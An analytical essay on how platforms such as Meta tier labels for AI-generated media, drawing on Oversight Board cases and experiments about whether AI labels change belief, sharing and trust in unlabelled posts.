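This post had plenty of warning signs. The page had 161,000 followers, and text on the video read "Live now". The news agency AFP had identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta's software sent the post to fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. The post drew 700,000 views, over three times as many as the disputed Kurdish copy.

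Even so, nobody escalated the video to the staff who could label it. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the Board selected the case on 18 November 2025, five months after the post and long after the 24 June ceasefire. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after that, and decided that a label would come too late.

The Oversight Board ruled in March 2026 that the video should have had a High Risk AI label. It found that the post was likely enough to deceive people about something important "at a critical time", meaning June, when missiles were falling on Haifa and people there needed reliable information. It added that Meta should have corrected its mistake as soon as the Board raised it, and that several versions, all unlabeled, were still circulating on Meta's platforms weeks after the post.

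Meta considered how urgent the matter was when it reviewed the post, while the Board looked at the situation when the post went up. A label in November could still be useful, because old war footage often resurfaces and people may go on citing it as evidence of what happened, though Meta is right that it couldn't help someone who had been worrying about relatives in June. Meta's approach also creates a bad incentive, because the longer the company takes to review a post, the stronger its case for not labelling it.

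Meta never applied the label. The Board's questions about who ran the page led Meta to disable three accounts for breaking its rules on matters such as misrepresented identity and spam, which also removed the page and the video.

### Three questions inside "importance"

People arguing about whether a post is important enough for a strong label may be asking whether its subject matters, whether the post itself could change what people do, or whether the moment is urgent. The answers can easily differ. War is a serious subject, but a fake war clip that 12 people have watched will probably change nothing. A faked voice message from a head teacher saying that school is closed is about something minor, but it could change what hundreds of parents do the next morning. A fake about a country's pension system may be serious and persuasive but not urgent, if nobody has to make a decision about pensions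 for a year.

Meta and the Board gave these answers, or implied them by their actions:

| Post | Does the subject matter? | Could this post change what people do? | Is the moment urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdish recording, unlabelled copy | Both: yes | Meta: not viral enough for review. Board: yes | Both: yes, with an election less than two weeks away |
| Duterte protest video | Board: yes. Meta didn't deny it | Meta: little, given its age and limited spread. Board: yes, as one of many similar videos | Meta: no, with the election two months off. Board: yes, because of the arrest |
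| Haifa war video | Both: yes | Board: yes, for civilians seeking information. Meta gave no analysis | Meta: no longer, when it reviewed the post. Board: yes, when the post appeared |

Two of the three cases depended largely on urgency, which isn't in the public rule. The subject wasn't the deciding factor in any of them, though that is what "public importance" most naturally means.

The question about a post's effect is the hardest to answer, because the effect depends on who sees the post as well as how many people do. The fake video of a Scottish councillor appeared in November 2025 in an album that had just over 5,000 views in total. It showed her welcoming refugees even if they commit rape. Meta concluded that it didn't merit an AI label, while a majority of the Oversight Board would have chosen the High Risk AI label if the video hadn't also broken the rules on hate speech. That many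 views would be trivial for a video of a president, but they could include a good share of the councillor's potential voters if the viewers live in her area, which view counts don't show.

Meta has used urgency to decide both how quickly to review a post and whether to label it. Urgency is a good reason to review a post quickly but a weaker reason to label it, since a slow deception can do as much damage as a sudden one. A platform could instead base the label on the post's subject and likely effect, and use urgency to decide which posts its staff review first. This would mean more work and more labels, and the top tier would become less rare.

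### Health and money, far from any event

Deception about health or money is seldom tied to a specific date. *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) describes a video that spread on Facebook in Czechia earlier that year. In it, an AI version of a real news anchor announced that a prominent cardiologist had died after someone pushed him under a metro train, while the video showed footage of an unrelated incident in New York. An AI version of the cardiologist then accused doctors and pharmacists of keeping patients suffering, and promoted a miracle cure that supposedly cleans the blood vessels.

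The video seems to meet the public rule easily. It looked like a real news report, AI had fabricated much of it, and heart disease matters to many people. A viewer who believed it might stop taking prescribed medicine. But no election or political crisis was nearby, so the video would probably have failed the standard Meta described in the Duterte case for lack of a critical event. It might have passed the looser standard in Meta's later reply.

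Meta didn't have to choose a label for the video, because it removed it after the Czech fact-checking project Demagog flagged it. Čejková thinks this was probably because Meta bans both misinformation that risks physical harm and the promotion of miracle cures. Removal comes before labelling in Meta's system, and it is the stronger protection against the worst health fakes. But it didn't stop the person who posted the video, whose profile was soon active again.

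Meta's rules may miss milder cases. Its ban on miracle cures covers only dangerous treatments with no legitimate health use, such as bleach. Suppose a video shows a realistic AI-generated doctor recommending beetroot capsules in place of blood pressure pills. The capsules are harmless, but stopping the pills is dangerous, though the harm might not appear for months. The ban might not apply because beetroot isn't dangerous, and the video might not get the High Risk label because nothing about it is urgent. Meta could still remove it under another rule, or a fact-checker might rate it. Otherwise, it would get at most the "AI info" label, which is also used for harmless images such as a picture of a beach.

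Financial deception raises a similar problem, because the harm is spread over so many posts that hardly any single scam post is a matter of public importance. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026) cites an estimate that people worldwide lose over $442 billion a year to online scams. The case involved an AI-generated video of a Buddhist monk on a real peace march in the United States. The monk asked for "warmth, love and prayers", and the post linked to a page selling paid subscriptions. The linked page described itself as an unofficial fan project, and the Facebook page called itself an "AI narrator".

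A majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up, partly because of those disclaimers, while a minority wanted it removed as deceptive. The Board found that the video should have had an AI Info label but didn't call for a High Risk one. That seems reasonable for a gentle request with disclaimers a click away. If the video had been more dishonest, the debate would probably have been about whether to remove it as fraud, so High Risk labels are of little use against ordinary scams.

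They could matter more for financial fakes that aren't selling anything. Suppose a realistic AI video shows the head of a bank admitting that the bank can't repay its depositors, at a time when no critical event is near. Fact-checkers would normally have weeks to look into the claim, but customers could start withdrawing their savings within hours. By the time the bank run counted as a critical event, a label would come too late for most customers.

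## Whether stronger labels change what people believe

A label that arrives in time is useful only if it changes what viewers believe or do. Tiers are worthwhile only if the strong label does this better than the plain label the post would otherwise have had.

Someone who watches the AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa may believe that a camera recorded it. They may also believe that missiles had destroyed that part of the city, as the video seems to show. It may persuade them of other things too, for example that their government should stay out of the war. They may also share it, whatever they believe. A label saying that AI made the video contradicts only the belief that a camera recorded it. Missiles were falling on Haifa that week, so a sensible viewer could dismiss the footage and still think the city had suffered badly.

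Researchers have measured all four outcomes, but mostly while varying the wording of a label, which is a poor match for the tiers platforms use. YouTube's two tiers differ in where the label appears, while Meta's differ in wording and in the pop-up before resharing.

### Stronger wording

Wittenberg and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on wording because they compared several labels on the same posts. In October and December 2023, they ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or engage with it in other ways, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's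 main claim.

In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) compared with no label. "False", which mentioned a review by independent fact-checkers, lowered it by 0.23 SD, and "Manipulated" by 0.27 SD. An SD measures how much people's answers vary, so it allows comparisons between experiments that use different scales. If answers on a five-point scale had an SD of 1.2 points, for example, these labels would have lowered the average by about 0.17, 0.28 and 0.32 points, far too little to turn a typical believer into a disbeliever.

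"Manipulated" did better than "AI-Generated" by 0.13 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.02 to 0.24. The difference is probably real but could be tiny. "False" did better than "AI-Generated" by 0.09 SD, with an interval that included zero. That is a surprisingly small advantage for a label indicating that fact-checkers have looked at the post.

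Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment tested labels built from separate statements. A label could describe the image as "generated using artificial intelligence" or, more vaguely, as "edited or digitally altered". It could also warn that the image "could mislead people", either alone or after one of those descriptions. The label that combined the AI description with the warning lowered belief by 0.34 SD, the largest effect on belief in either experiment.

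Together, the two statements still lowered belief by less than the sum of their separate effects. The reported averages imply that the AI statement alone lowered belief by about 0.23 SD and the warning alone by about 0.21 SD, which add up to 0.44 SD. For tiers, the relevant figure is the gain from adding the warning to the AI statement, which was only about 0.11 SD.

The two statements probably convey some of the same information. Many people seem to take "AI-generated" to mean "don't believe this", even though it describes only the image's origin. Participants rated the plain AI label as more helpful than the "could mislead" label for working out whether the content was true. Anyone who already reads the plain label as a warning would learn little from an explicit one. People who already doubt a claim also have less room to lower their belief in it.

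The shortfall of 0.10 SD could be chance, since its confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.25. The pattern is clearer in participants' ratings of the image itself, where the combined effect was 0.19 SD smaller than the sum and the interval excluded zero. For those ratings, adding the warning to the AI statement increased the effect by only about 0.05 SD. This makes sense because someone who knows that AI generated a picture learns nothing more about the picture from a warning that it could mislead, though they may still learn something about the claim.

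These experiments were large enough to show that labels work but somewhat small for comparing one label with another. Detecting a true difference of 0.11 SD four times out of five takes roughly 1,300 people in each group, and the second experiment had about 700. Stronger wording is therefore plausibly more effective, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

In a much smaller experiment, students found AI-generated images about equally believable whether the labels were short or detailed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 students images with one of three labels. The shortest said "AI-generated", a longer one described the picture and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events. Students did find the longest label the clearest and most informative.

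The researchers chose half of the images to be high-stakes, such as protests and police, and half to be harmless, such as mountains and animals. Students were more suspicious of the high-stakes images overall, but the longer labels made no more difference for those images than for the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues still suggest that detailed labels may be more important for high-stakes content. Their results support using detailed labels there to inform people, but not to reduce belief. But with so few students and only six AI images, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.11 SD.

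None of these labels matches Meta's wording exactly. Meta's High Risk label is closest to the "edited or digitally altered" statement, which on its own lowered belief by about 0.17 SD, less than the plain AI statement did. The words "to seem real" in Meta's label suggest deception, which might make it more effective. Meta's plain label, "AI info", is vaguer than "AI-generated" and may be weaker than anything Wittenberg and colleagues tested. So the real gap between Meta's tiers could be larger or smaller than the one in the experiment.

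### Sharing

Plain AI labels had almost no effect on whether people said they would share a post. "AI-Generated" lowered sharing intentions by 0.04 SD in the first of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments and 0.07 SD in the second, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI ("Manipulated", "False" and "Artificial") all lowered sharing intentions. The second experiment gave less support for stronger wording, because the effects were smaller and many were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

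Experiments on ordinary misinformation warnings show a similar gap. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), every warning made people trust false information less, whether it came from a platform, fact-checkers, other users or an AI system, but only some made them less willing to share it. One likely reason is that people share things for many purposes. Some might share a picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket because it is funny, whether or not they think it is real, and others share a suspicious picture to ask their friends about it.

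People may also act differently on their phones than they say they would in a survey. Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* describes research in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that compared TikTok posts with and without an AI disclosure. Posts with the disclosure received around 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without it. Comparable posts may still differ in quality, but the researchers also ran eight experiments to check the result. As Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, lower engagement could discourage creators from disclosing AI use. However, it isn't evidence about false belief, since someone who was never mistaken about an AI-made song or landscape may decline to like it because they admire it less.

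### Why a label can leave an argument intact

People may believe a label about where content came from and still be just as persuaded by the content. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans in July 2024 to read a short argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

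Most participants believed these labels, including 94.6% of those told that the author was AI and 89.3% of those told that it was a human expert. With no label, only 31% thought the author was AI. The AI label therefore greatly changed beliefs about who wrote the arguments, but it didn't measurably change how persuasive they were. Reading the arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even if the label reduced support by 1.73 points, that would be less than a fifth of the average increase. Judgements of accuracy and willingness to share didn't change significantly either.

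A photograph of a bombed city is evidence because a camera was there, so it stops being evidence once readers learn that AI generated it. An argument for paying student athletes, by contrast, gives reasons that readers can weigh for themselves. If colleges earn a fortune from the athletes' work, that is a reason to pay them whoever points it out. Gallegos and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to write logical, fact-based messages, suggest that such messages are broadly credible whatever their source.

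The result might not extend to every text. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages, so there was no false belief for a label to prevent. They also described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than a platform's label would be. If a message relied on invented statistics, readers would have to trust the author for the numbers, and a label might reduce its credibility more.

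In a British experiment, labelling an article as AI-generated had a small effect on how accurate readers judged it to be but none on their opinions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 adults, so its results are more representative than those from volunteers on survey websites. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but support for the policy barely changed.

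Wang and colleagues think support may depend on settled political views, which a single article is unlikely to change. The label's position may also have contributed, since participants reached it only after reading the whole article.

Fake videos seem to keep some influence even when people know they are fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, reports three experiments, with between 175 and 275 participants each, in which people watched deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. According to a summary of the paper by OwnYourAI, a significant proportion of the participants still relied on the video when judging guilt, despite a warning that it was fake.

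Deepfakes of politicians can have a similar effect without any label. In *Beyond Credibility*, people found a deepfake of a politician hard to believe but still came away with a false belief and a worse view of the politician. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes research in which even fact-checks did not fully restore a politician's reputation. A fact-check gives people much more information than the words "digitally created or altered with AI", so a stronger label seems unlikely to fully restore it either.

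### Loss of belief in true content

Every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. Platforms also put AI labels on accurate content, where the same fall is harmful. A charity might use AI to illustrate an accurate leaflet about heart attacks. A label that lowers belief equally in true and false posts doesn't help people tell them apart.

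The evidence of this cost is fairly consistent. Wang and colleagues' label made an ordinary policy article seem less accurate. They also cite an earlier finding by Altay and Gilardi that people were more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Readers tended to assume that AI had produced the whole story. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a similar result for pictures. In that study, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 2025), labels made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with AI-generated images.

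In an experiment by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang, AI labels led people to find true posts less credible and false posts more credible. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 433 people recruited in the spring of 2024 rated posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. The posts contained either correct scientific information or misinformation, and each kind appeared both with and without an AI label.

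The label may have made people less confident in their own judgement. If they would normally rate a true post at 4 out of 5 and a false one at 2, extra uncertainty could pull both ratings towards 3. Another possible explanation is that some readers see AI as knowledgeable or impartial about science, which would help explain why ratings rose for false posts but not why they fell for true ones. Participants with negative attitudes towards AI marked down labelled true posts especially heavily, but even they rated false posts as somewhat more credible when labelled.

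Lin and Zhang propose graded labels in response, with stronger warnings on medical information than on technology news, for example. They also suggest stating that nobody has independently verified the content. But they only compared one plain label with no label, so their experiment shows a problem with plain labels, not that stronger ones would solve it. They say their proposals need more research.

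In *It Works When It Works*, AI labels on political images didn't change how truthful people thought the images were or whether they intended to engage with them. The labels did make people think that humans had been less involved in creating the images, whether or not AI had actually made them.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out what happened to each outcome when people saw an AI label. Dashes mark outcomes with no reported result.

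| Experiment | Content | Belief about the image or its origin | Belief in the claim or text | Opinion of the policy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images | Image less credible | Lower | – | Little change |
| *It Works When It Works* | Political images | Less human involvement | No change | – | No change |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | Most people believed the label | No change | No change | No change |
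| Wang and colleagues | News article | – | Slightly lower | No change | Less interest in the topic |
| Lin and Zhang | Science posts | – | Lower if true, higher if false | – | – |

Study results conflict mainly on whether labels change how much people believe the content. Labels reliably affect what people think about an image or its origin, but they haven't changed opinions about policies.

Results for images may differ partly because some claims depended more on the picture than others. Wittenberg and colleagues asked about specific claims that a fabricated image seemed to prove, so a participant who rejected the image often had no other reason to believe the claim. People may judge other political images by what they already know about the politician or event. Sample size could also be a factor. An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect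 of 0.14 SD, so a smaller one could report "no change" even if the label had an effect of that size.

The effect of a label on text probably depends on who readers would otherwise think wrote it. Wang and colleagues' label replaced an apparent BBC journalist with ChatGPT, while Gallegos and colleagues' replaced an unknown author with an expert AI. That would explain why only the first made the text seem less accurate. Lin and Zhang's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, and it would be unwise to base a policy on it until someone repeats the experiment with other topics and on other platforms.

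The case for tiers is mostly about realistic images, video and audio, where labels work best. The fake video of the bombed city is closer to Wittenberg and colleagues' images than to an essay about student athletes. But a caption can also make an argument, and a label on the video won't necessarily weaken it. If someone posts the video with a paragraph about why the war is unjust, the label may discredit the video as evidence but leave the paragraph with most of its persuasive power.

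### More prominent labels

None of these experiments changed only the prominence of an AI label and measured whether people believed a false claim. This is a serious gap because most tiers change the label's prominence. The experiments on wording can't show, for example, whether YouTube's 2026 redesign helped.

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of designs, tested ten labels on 911 people, with a control group that saw no labels. Everyone saw the same eight images, four real and four AI-made or AI-edited, including deepfakes. Several features of the labels varied at once: wording, colour, icon, position and amount of detail. Some labels used red and the word "Deepfake", and at least one of these covered part of the picture. Others said "Made with AI" in neutral colours.

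All ten labels made people more likely to think that AI had created or altered the images, including the real ones. Two neutral "Made with AI" labels were the most effective. The red "Deepfake" labels did worse, partly because participants weren't sure that "deepfake" meant AI, and many disliked labels that hid part of the image. One participant wrote, "I would trust the image more than the label". A more conspicuous label can therefore be less effective, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from colour or position, because the wording also differed.

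Comparing the two best labels comes closest to testing whether position matters. They had the same wording, but one appeared at the top of the image with a diamond-shaped icon and the other at the bottom without it. Their average scores were almost identical, at 3.46 and 3.50 out of 5. Design as a whole explained only about 0.6% of the variation in people's answers. This might suggest that platforms can put a clearly worded label anywhere.

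But the experiment couldn't show the main benefit of a more prominent label, that more people notice it. Gamage and colleagues asked participants a question about the label's content and excluded anyone who answered incorrectly. This is a reasonable way to remove careless respondents, but it also removes people who overlooked the label, whom a more prominent label is supposed to reach.

Labels in this experiment also had no significant effect on willingness to like, comment on or share the images. But people who saw no labels rated their likelihood of liking the images below 2 out of 5 on average, which left little room for a decline. That may help explain why a survey can find no change when researchers find fewer likes on TikTok.

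### Noticing a label

How many people notice a label could matter more than how strongly it is worded. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that noticing a plain AI label lowers a viewer's belief by 0.3 SD. If half of the people scrolling past notice it, average belief falls by 0.15 SD. If the same label is moved to a place where nine in ten notice it, average belief falls by 0.27 SD. The extra 0.12 SD is about the same as the further drop that the added warning produced among Wittenberg and colleagues' participants. Experiments that present one post at a time may underestimate the effect of prominence because participants have nothing else to look at. Even so, some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had missed the banner at first.

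In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces for four seconds each. Some faces had a small white box in the bottom right corner that said "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and some of these labels were false. The label didn't make people look at the picture any sooner. But they looked around labelled AI faces more than unlabelled ones, with about 4% more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), each about 5% shorter. Total viewing time hardly changed.

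The participants may have been checking the face against the label. Some of the extra fixations may also have been on the label itself, because the count covered the whole picture, including the label's corner. Brain recordings suggested, though not conclusively, that people registered the label early and reconsidered the face when the label was wrong. The researchers kept the label's size and position constant, so the results don't show whether a larger one would attract more attention. The participants also had more reason to read the label than someone scrolling through holiday pictures, because after every face they had to judge whether AI had helped to create it.

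Covering the content with a screen until the viewer chooses to see it would largely keep viewers from missing the label. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy for inattention, but didn't test it. LeeYouk built something similar, a feed that can blur the AI-generated parts of an image and display the creator's explanation over them. Fifteen viewers tried it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the explanations to judge the posts, but didn't consistently trust the content when they thought well of the disclosure. The trial was too small to measure false belief, and it didn't compare the blur with an ordinary label.

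A cover also does more harm than a small label if the content turns out to be real. Viewers who scroll past a blurred photograph of an actual air strike never see the evidence, while a small label leaves the picture visible.

### Seeing the label again and again

Most of these experiments measured how people respond the first time they see a label. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person one post with an unfamiliar label, so they couldn't measure banner blindness, where people learn to ignore labels they see often. If AI labels lose their effect with repetition, as earlier research on other warnings suggests, the plain label's effect after a year in people's feeds is probably smaller than the 0.14 SD measured.

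Wang and colleagues found a hint that familiarity with AI weakens a label's effect. Half of their participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in the news before they read the article. The results imply that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points in this group, compared with 0.24 in the other. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. More than two years later, AI is much more familiar, so plain labels may have less effect on false content too, though they would also do less harm to true content.

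Rarity could turn out to be the best argument for a strong label. If people get used to a label because they see it constantly, one they see twice a year should keep more of its effect, even if the two perform almost equally well in a survey. A fair test would have to give people a feed full of plain labels for several weeks, then show some of them a false post with the rare label and others the same post with the plain one. A single-exposure experiment can't detect this advantage because both labels are new to the participants.

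## What people infer from a weak label or none

Labels can also change how people see posts without them. In the Iraqi Kurdistan case, a voter who had seen the High Risk label on one copy of the recording might have assumed that Meta had checked an unlabeled copy and found nothing wrong. In fact, Meta had automatically closed a user's report about the unlabeled copy.

Two separate effects could be at work here. The implied truth effect occurs when people think a claim is probably true because nobody has marked it as false. With the implied authenticity effect, people think a camera probably took an image because nobody has marked it as AI. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the worry about images early on, calling it an "implied un-manipulated effect".

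A missing AI label can mislead viewers when a real photograph accompanies a false claim. Suppose someone posts a genuine photo of a flooded street in Jakarta and says it shows Manila. If the platform labels nearly all AI images, the missing label is good evidence that a camera took the photo, but it is no evidence about the city. A viewer may correctly infer that the photo is real, then wrongly infer that the caption is true. Better AI detection doesn't prevent that mistake and could make the caption more convincing.

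### Warnings on false headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) first documented the effect for news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Fact-checkers may have approved a headline that has no warning, or they may never have looked at it. The researchers modelled a reader who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking new evidence into account. This reader should believe a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't, whatever they believed at first and however likely they think fact-checkers are to have examined it or to make mistakes.

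So the effect doesn't require anyone to be confused. Once some false headlines carry warnings, the headlines without warnings are more reliable on average. But the false headlines still among them gain credibility too.

In the first experiment, in the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered belief in the marked headlines by 0.032. Belief in the unmarked headlines rose by 0.011, about equally for true and false ones. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the warning or didn't understand it.

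A small rise in belief can outweigh a larger fall if it applies to many more headlines. Suppose that 20 of 100 false headlines carry warnings. Belief falls by 0.032 for each of those 20, a total of 0.64, but rises by 0.011 for each of the other 80, a total of 0.88. The warnings therefore slightly increase belief in false news overall. On these figures, fact-checkers would have to mark about a quarter of false headlines for the two effects to cancel out. Pennycook and colleagues give a threshold of one-third.

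Delays in labeling make this worse. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took over three days to add the "disputed" tag after fact-checkers disputed an article. During those days, the article had no warning while other false articles did. Similarly, a post waiting for Meta's policy staff to consider a High Risk label goes without that label while other posts carry it.

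The second experiment, in February 2019, used a much more obvious mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The stamp appeared on three-quarters of the false headlines. The participants, 1,568 social media users, said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. Stamping reduced this to 16.1% for the false headlines that were stamped but raised it to 36.2% for those that weren't.

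Both effects were larger than in the first experiment, probably in part because the stamp was bigger. A stronger label on some posts might therefore give more credibility to the rest. But the researchers also explained the system in advance, marked a larger share of the headlines and measured sharing instead of belief, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the stamp.

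Another group saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. In this group, the implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly, and participants were willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues' model predicts the disappearance because, once approved headlines have their own stamp, a headline with no stamp is one that nobody has checked. Participants' explanations fit this. Of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both kinds.

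### Experiments with AI labels

An AI label concerns origin, so it might not have the same side effect as a fact-checker's verdict. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, 2026). Each participant saw 12 posts, six with authentic news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and said whether the event shown in each had taken place. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on half of the AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

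Each label lowered belief in the image it was attached to by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), a small implied authenticity effect about a fifth the size of the drop for labelled images.

Some of that rise may have been an improvement, because belief in the authentic photographs, which showed events that had happened, rose by a statistically significant 0.024. Belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which was not significant. The difference between the two increases wasn't significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the experiment was too small to determine whether labels helped people trust real photos without also increasing belief in the fakes.

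If the true rise in belief for unlabelled fakes is 0.011, a platform has to label only about 11% of fakes before average belief in them falls. If the rise is 0.019, the threshold is about 17%. Both thresholds are lower than the one for headlines. However, these calculations use effects measured when half of the AI images had labels, and they count every fake equally. A platform could label 40% of its fakes, nearly all of them harmless, and reduce average belief in fakes while making the few dangerous ones it missed more convincing.

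People designing label tiers would also benefit from knowing whether a "Misleading" label reassures people about unlabelled posts more than an "AI-generated" one does. Pawelczyk and colleagues combined the groups that saw these labels when they estimated this side effect, so their main result doesn't show whether the labels differ. Their participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and unusually skilled at using the internet.

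Two larger projects had different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI-generated media had labels, people judged the unlabelled content to be more authentic. But *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images, apparently because two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labelled images made later unlabelled ones seem more likely to be human-made, but it also made people more suspicious of images in general. Either reaction could easily be stronger on a real platform, depending on how many labels people see and how worried they already are about AI.

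None of these results shows whether people go on to believe false captions beside real photos. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, comes closest, because it varied the image and the claim separately. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union each judged 24 news-like posts. The posts paired human-made or AI-generated images with true or false claims, in all four combinations. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes on the wrong images.

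People in the groups with labels were better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images, but they were also more likely to reject true claims illustrated that way. They also more often believed false claims that accompanied human-made images, the same problem as in the earlier example of the flooded street from Jakarta. In the group with accurate labels, anyone who took an unlabelled image to be human-made was right, but the claim it accompanied could still be false.

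Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a statistic called sensitivity, which is zero if someone accepts true and false claims equally often. It was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. Someone who accepts half of all true claims would score about 0.47 if they accepted 32% of false ones, and about 0.41 if they accepted 34%. The study used a set of posts that was half AI-generated and half false. In a feed with fewer false claims beside real photographs, this mistake would have fewer chances to do harm.

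It is less clear why the labels had this effect. People may have assumed that the platform would label anything false (an implied truth effect). Or watching for AI may have distracted them from older tricks such as misleading captions. Sandra Höltervennhoff suggests in Koltermann (2026), *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi with AI labels on headlines found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be limited to posts with pictures.

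### How much a missing label should reassure someone

A missing label is weak evidence that a post is real, so some extra trust is reasonable. How much depends on what share of AI posts the platform labels.

Suppose AI made 300 of 1,000 realistic-looking posts, and the platform labels 120 of those 300 and no real photographs. That leaves 880 unlabelled posts, 180 of them AI-made. Before looking for a label, a viewer should think there is a 30% chance that a given post is AI-made. If it has no label, the viewer should lower this to 180/880, or about 20%.

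Now suppose the viewer thinks the platform labels 90% of AI posts. They would then expect 270 of the 300 AI posts to have labels, leaving 30 AI posts among the 730 unlabelled ones, or about 4%. The viewer is right to trust unlabelled posts more, but trusts them far too much, because the actual risk is five times as high as they think.

In general, if AI made a share *p* of posts and the platform labels a share *c* of those, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is *p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *pc*). The viewer in the example uses this formula correctly but with the wrong value of *c*.

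People probably don't all assume that labelling is nearly complete. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 67.3% of the people who had seen a label on every AI image still said afterwards that some AI images had lacked one. The question may have prompted that answer, but the result suggests that many people expect some AI images to be unlabelled. The labels still influenced respondents' judgements. A viewer can know that labels are unreliable and still not think about it while scrolling past a particular picture.

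Labelling more AI posts leaves fewer unlabelled fakes but makes each one more credible. If the platform in the example actually labelled 90% of AI posts, viewers would be right to put the risk at 4%, and the makers of the remaining 30 fakes would benefit from that trust. This gives people who want to deceive a stronger reason to evade labelling. That isn't a good reason to label less, because 30 convincing fakes are probably better than 180 slightly less convincing ones, although this depends on which 30 get through.

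### What a standard label might suggest

Tiers add another signal, because a post can now have a standard label instead of a high-risk one. Suppose 50 of the 300 AI-made posts are high-stakes deceptions, such as a fake video of a bombed city. The platform gives 10 of them the high-risk label and 12 the standard label, and leaves the other 28 unlabelled. All the other labelled posts have the standard label.

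| Label | Posts | High-stakes deceptions | Share of posts that are high-stakes deceptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-risk | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Standard | 110 | 12 | 11% |
| None | 880 | 28 | 3% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

In this example, a viewer who took the standard label to mean that a post was safe would be wrong. A post with the standard label is more than three times as likely to be a high-stakes deception as a post with no label, because all the labelled posts are AI-made.

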